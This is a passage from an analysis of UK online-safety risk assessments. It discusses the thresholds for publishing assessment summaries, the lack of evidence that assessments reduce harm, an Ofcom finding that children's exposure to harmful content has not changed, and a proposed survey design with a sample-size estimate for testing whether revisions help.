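In the UK, the duty to publish summaries of risk assessments should make platforms' ratings easier to challenge. It covers search services with more than 7 million monthly UK users, and services with a recommender system and more than 34 million, or more than 7 million if users can also forward or reshare content. A charity could then compare a platform's own rating with a survey of its users. That comparison would be much stronger evidence than a figure that combines six sites.

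These proposals are based on faults that reviewers found in the documents. Ofcom, ECNL and the Knight Georgetown Institute do not report any trial comparing the accuracy of ratings from companies that adopted the changes with ratings from companies that did not.

### Whether assessments reduce harm

No published study appears to show that carrying out a risk assessment, or a better one, reduces harm. The reviews of Ofcom's records and the EU reports evaluate the quality of documents. Tessa and colleagues measured platforms' actions, but not how those actions affected voters.

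The closest evidence on outcomes comes from Ofcom, which reported in October 2026 that the new safety measures had not "significantly" changed how many children suffer harm from social media (William, 2026, *Online safety laws has so far not helped protect children in UK*). The Lords committee's chair described the finding as no significant change in children's exposure to harmful content nine months after the children's duties took effect in July 2025.

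This tests the whole system, including age checks, codes and enforcement, so it can't isolate the effect of assessments. Wright suggested that exposure might have stayed level because new harms had increased while the Act limited others. That is possible but needs evidence, for example from a similar country without such a law. Woods pointed out that the codes took time to arrive and that enforcement has only just begun. Weak assessments may also have led companies to choose weak measures, in which case better assessments could still make a difference.

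Ofcom could test this more directly by surveying young users before and after the revisions, both on the services it told to revise their ratings and on similar services it left alone. If exposure fell only on the first group of services, the revisions would be a likely cause, provided nothing else had changed there at the same time. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in weekly exposure from 35% to 30% on one service, Ofcom would need about 1,400 young users in each survey, and more to compare that fall with the change on another service.
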